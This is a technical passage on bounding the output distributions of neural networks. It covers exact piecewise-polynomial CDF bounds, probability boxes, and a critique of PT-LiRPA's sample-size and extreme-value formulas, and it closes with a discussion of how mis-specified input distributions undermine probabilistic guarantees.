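A designer may want bounds for every threshold at once, which means bounding the cumulative distribution function $F(y)=P(g(X)\le y)$. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) first compute $F(y)$ exactly for input densities that are polynomial on each of finitely many pieces. Because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many polytopes, $F(y)$ is then a sum of integrals of polynomials over polytopes. They cut each polytope into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and apply a known exact formula to each.

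For A with uniform inputs, the density is the constant 1/4, so the calculation reduces to adding up areas, which gave the earlier formula $F(u)=((1+u)/2)^2$. Kofnov and colleagues give a less trivial example, a small network that classifies irises from two measurements of the flower. They assume the inputs follow Beta(2, 2) and Beta(3, 2) distributions. The densities are the polynomials $6x(1-x)$ and $12x^2(1-x)$, so the result is again exact.

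Other densities are bounded by two piecewise polynomials, one below and one above. Integrating them over the region where the output is at most $y$ gives a lower and an upper bound on $F(y)$. For networks with other activation functions, Kofnov and colleagues construct one ReLU network that is never above the given network and another that is never below it. Using finer pieces brings both pairs as close together as desired. In tests on three small datasets, the bounds contained the true distribution everywhere, while estimates from a competing method and even from large random samples fell outside the bounds in places.

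The method is again limited by the number of polytopes, which can grow like the width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. The bounds also require a bounded input region, so for Gaussian noise they apply only to the part of the distribution inside that region.

A probability box is a pair of functions that encloses an unknown cumulative distribution function. The bounds of Kofnov and colleagues form a probability box for the network's output. An engineer can also start from a probability box for the inputs if, for example, a sensor's noise is only approximately known.

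Suppose the two inputs of A are independent, and the distribution function of each differs from the uniform one by at most 0.02 at every point. Then $P(x_1>0.9)$ lies between 0.03 and 0.07 instead of being exactly 0.05, and $P(|x_2|>0.9)$ lies between 0.06 and 0.14. Adding up the eight pieces of the example square with the least and most favourable values shows that the probability that A exceeds 0.9 is between 0.057 and 0.14 for every pair of inputs that meets these conditions.

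Unknown dependence between the inputs can matter even when their individual distributions are exactly right. If both inputs are uniform but may depend on each other in any way, the probability can be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The probability is 0.15 when $|x_2|$ exceeds 0.9 only for $x_1$ between 0 and 0.9, so the two ways of producing a large output never coincide. It is 0.05 when $|x_2|$ exceeds 0.9 only for $x_1<-0.1$, where A stays below 0.9 anyway.

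### Sampling inside a linear relaxation

PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, also attaches a probability to its results. It makes the worst-case claim that a linear function stays below the network on the box. The probability concerns the chance that the verifier's random samples make this claim false, not noise in deployment.

In deeper layers, the hidden ranges that a relaxation starts from are usually too wide. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random points from the box, records the smallest and largest value at each unit, and builds the relaxation from those ranges. This can't help with A or B, because a block's hidden ranges are already exact. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two hidden layers of two units each, whose exact minimum is −33. In the second layer, sampling 10,000 points shrinks one unit's range from [−36, 28] to about [−36, 21.9] and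 the other's from [0, 32] to [0, 19.9]. CROWN's lower bound then improves from −42 to −34.4.

The weaker of the paper's two guarantees is that, with probability $\psi$, the bound holds on at least a fraction $R$ of the box. For a single unit, the paper's formula for the number of samples is $n\ge\ln(1-\psi)/\ln R$, which gives 4,603 for $R=0.999$ and $\psi=0.99$. That number is correct for one end of the range, but for both ends together it gives only 94% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 6,636 samples. The number rises further for several units. By the paper's formula, the illustration with four hidden units needs about 24,000 samples per unit.

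A guarantee for 99.9% of the box is close to a guarantee against noise but offers little protection against an adversary. For a linear function of 784 inputs with Gaussian weights, for example, the largest output from 10,000 random inputs is about 4 standard deviations above the mean, while the true maximum is 39 standard deviations above it. The sampled range would be only about a tenth as wide as the exact one.

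Marzari and colleagues therefore add a correction that is meant to cover the whole box. It uses extreme value theory, which infers how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sampled values $Y_1\le Y_2$ from the way the samples thin out. The corrected lower end is

$$Y_1-\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a}-1},$$

where $p$ is the allowed chance of error. The number $a$ describes the thinning, because the probability of landing within $t$ of the minimum is proportional to $t^a$ for small $t$.

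The exponent in this formula appears to be inverted, and $(1-p)^{-a}$ should be $(1-p)^{-1/a}$. This follows because, in a large sample, the ratio of the distances of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the true minimum, raised to the power $a$, is uniform between 0 and 1. The two expressions agree only for $a=1$. With the printed formula, the chance of covering the true minimum is $(1-p)^{a^2}$ instead of $1-p$. For the unit $x_1+x_2$ on the example square, $a=2$, so a nominal 95% bound has only 81% coverage. On a box with $n$ inputs, a linear unit that depends on all of them has $a=n$, so the shortfall is far worse when $n$ is large.

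At a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA's reported certified radii were up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times those of two related probabilistic methods, one of them PROVEN. It also gave answers on competition problems that sound verifiers had left unresolved. But if the software uses the printed correction, the true confidence may be well below 99%, and part of the gain over sound methods may come from ranges that are too narrow.

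### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Every bound on an output probability so far depends on the assumed input distribution, which is often chosen for convenience. A violation rate of 1.43% under uniform inputs means that the network violates the property in 1.43% of the input box's volume. This can differ from the share of aircraft encounters that would go wrong, because real encounters aren't spread evenly over the box.

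A bound that assumes independent noise can be far too low if the noise is correlated. Suppose a linear function adds up 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to $\varepsilon$. For independent noise, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the sum rises by more than $120\,\varepsilon$ with probability at most 0.0001. If a change in brightness instead moves all pixels by the same amount, uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the probability is 0.42. The bound fails only because the pixels no longer change independently, since the distribution of each pixel's change is still one that the inequality allows.

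Methods that cut the input space have an advantage when the input distribution changes, because what CROWN proves about the network on a box doesn't depend on the distribution. These methods can keep the finished pieces and only need to add up their probabilities again under the new distribution. The gap between the bounds may widen if the new distribution puts more weight on undecided pieces, which can then be cut further.

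A bound can also hold over a whole family of distributions. The Hoeffding form of PROVEN holds for all independent inputs in the box with the stated means. Cantelli's inequality holds for all input distributions that give the output the same mean and variance. Another family contains every distribution that gives each event a probability within $\tau$ of its probability under the assumed distribution. With $\tau=0.05$, the probability that A exceeds 0.9 is at most 0.1475. This family is of little use for rare failures, because a bound of one in a million becomes slightly more than $\tau$.

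For rare events, limiting the ratio of the densities works better. If the true density is never more than $c$ times the assumed one, no event is more than $c$ times as probable as calculated. For A, any density within 10% of the uniform one gives a probability between 0.088 and 0.107. In high dimensions, however, small errors multiply. If the true density of each of 784 independent pixels can be 1.1 times the assumed one, the ratio for the whole image can reach $1.1^{784}$, more than $10^{32}$.

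A wider family of input distributions brings the bound closer to the worst case. If the family contains every distribution on the box, it includes one that puts all its probability on the worst input. The largest probability of failure is then 1 if any bad input exists and 0 otherwise, and determining which requires a sound bound on the output.
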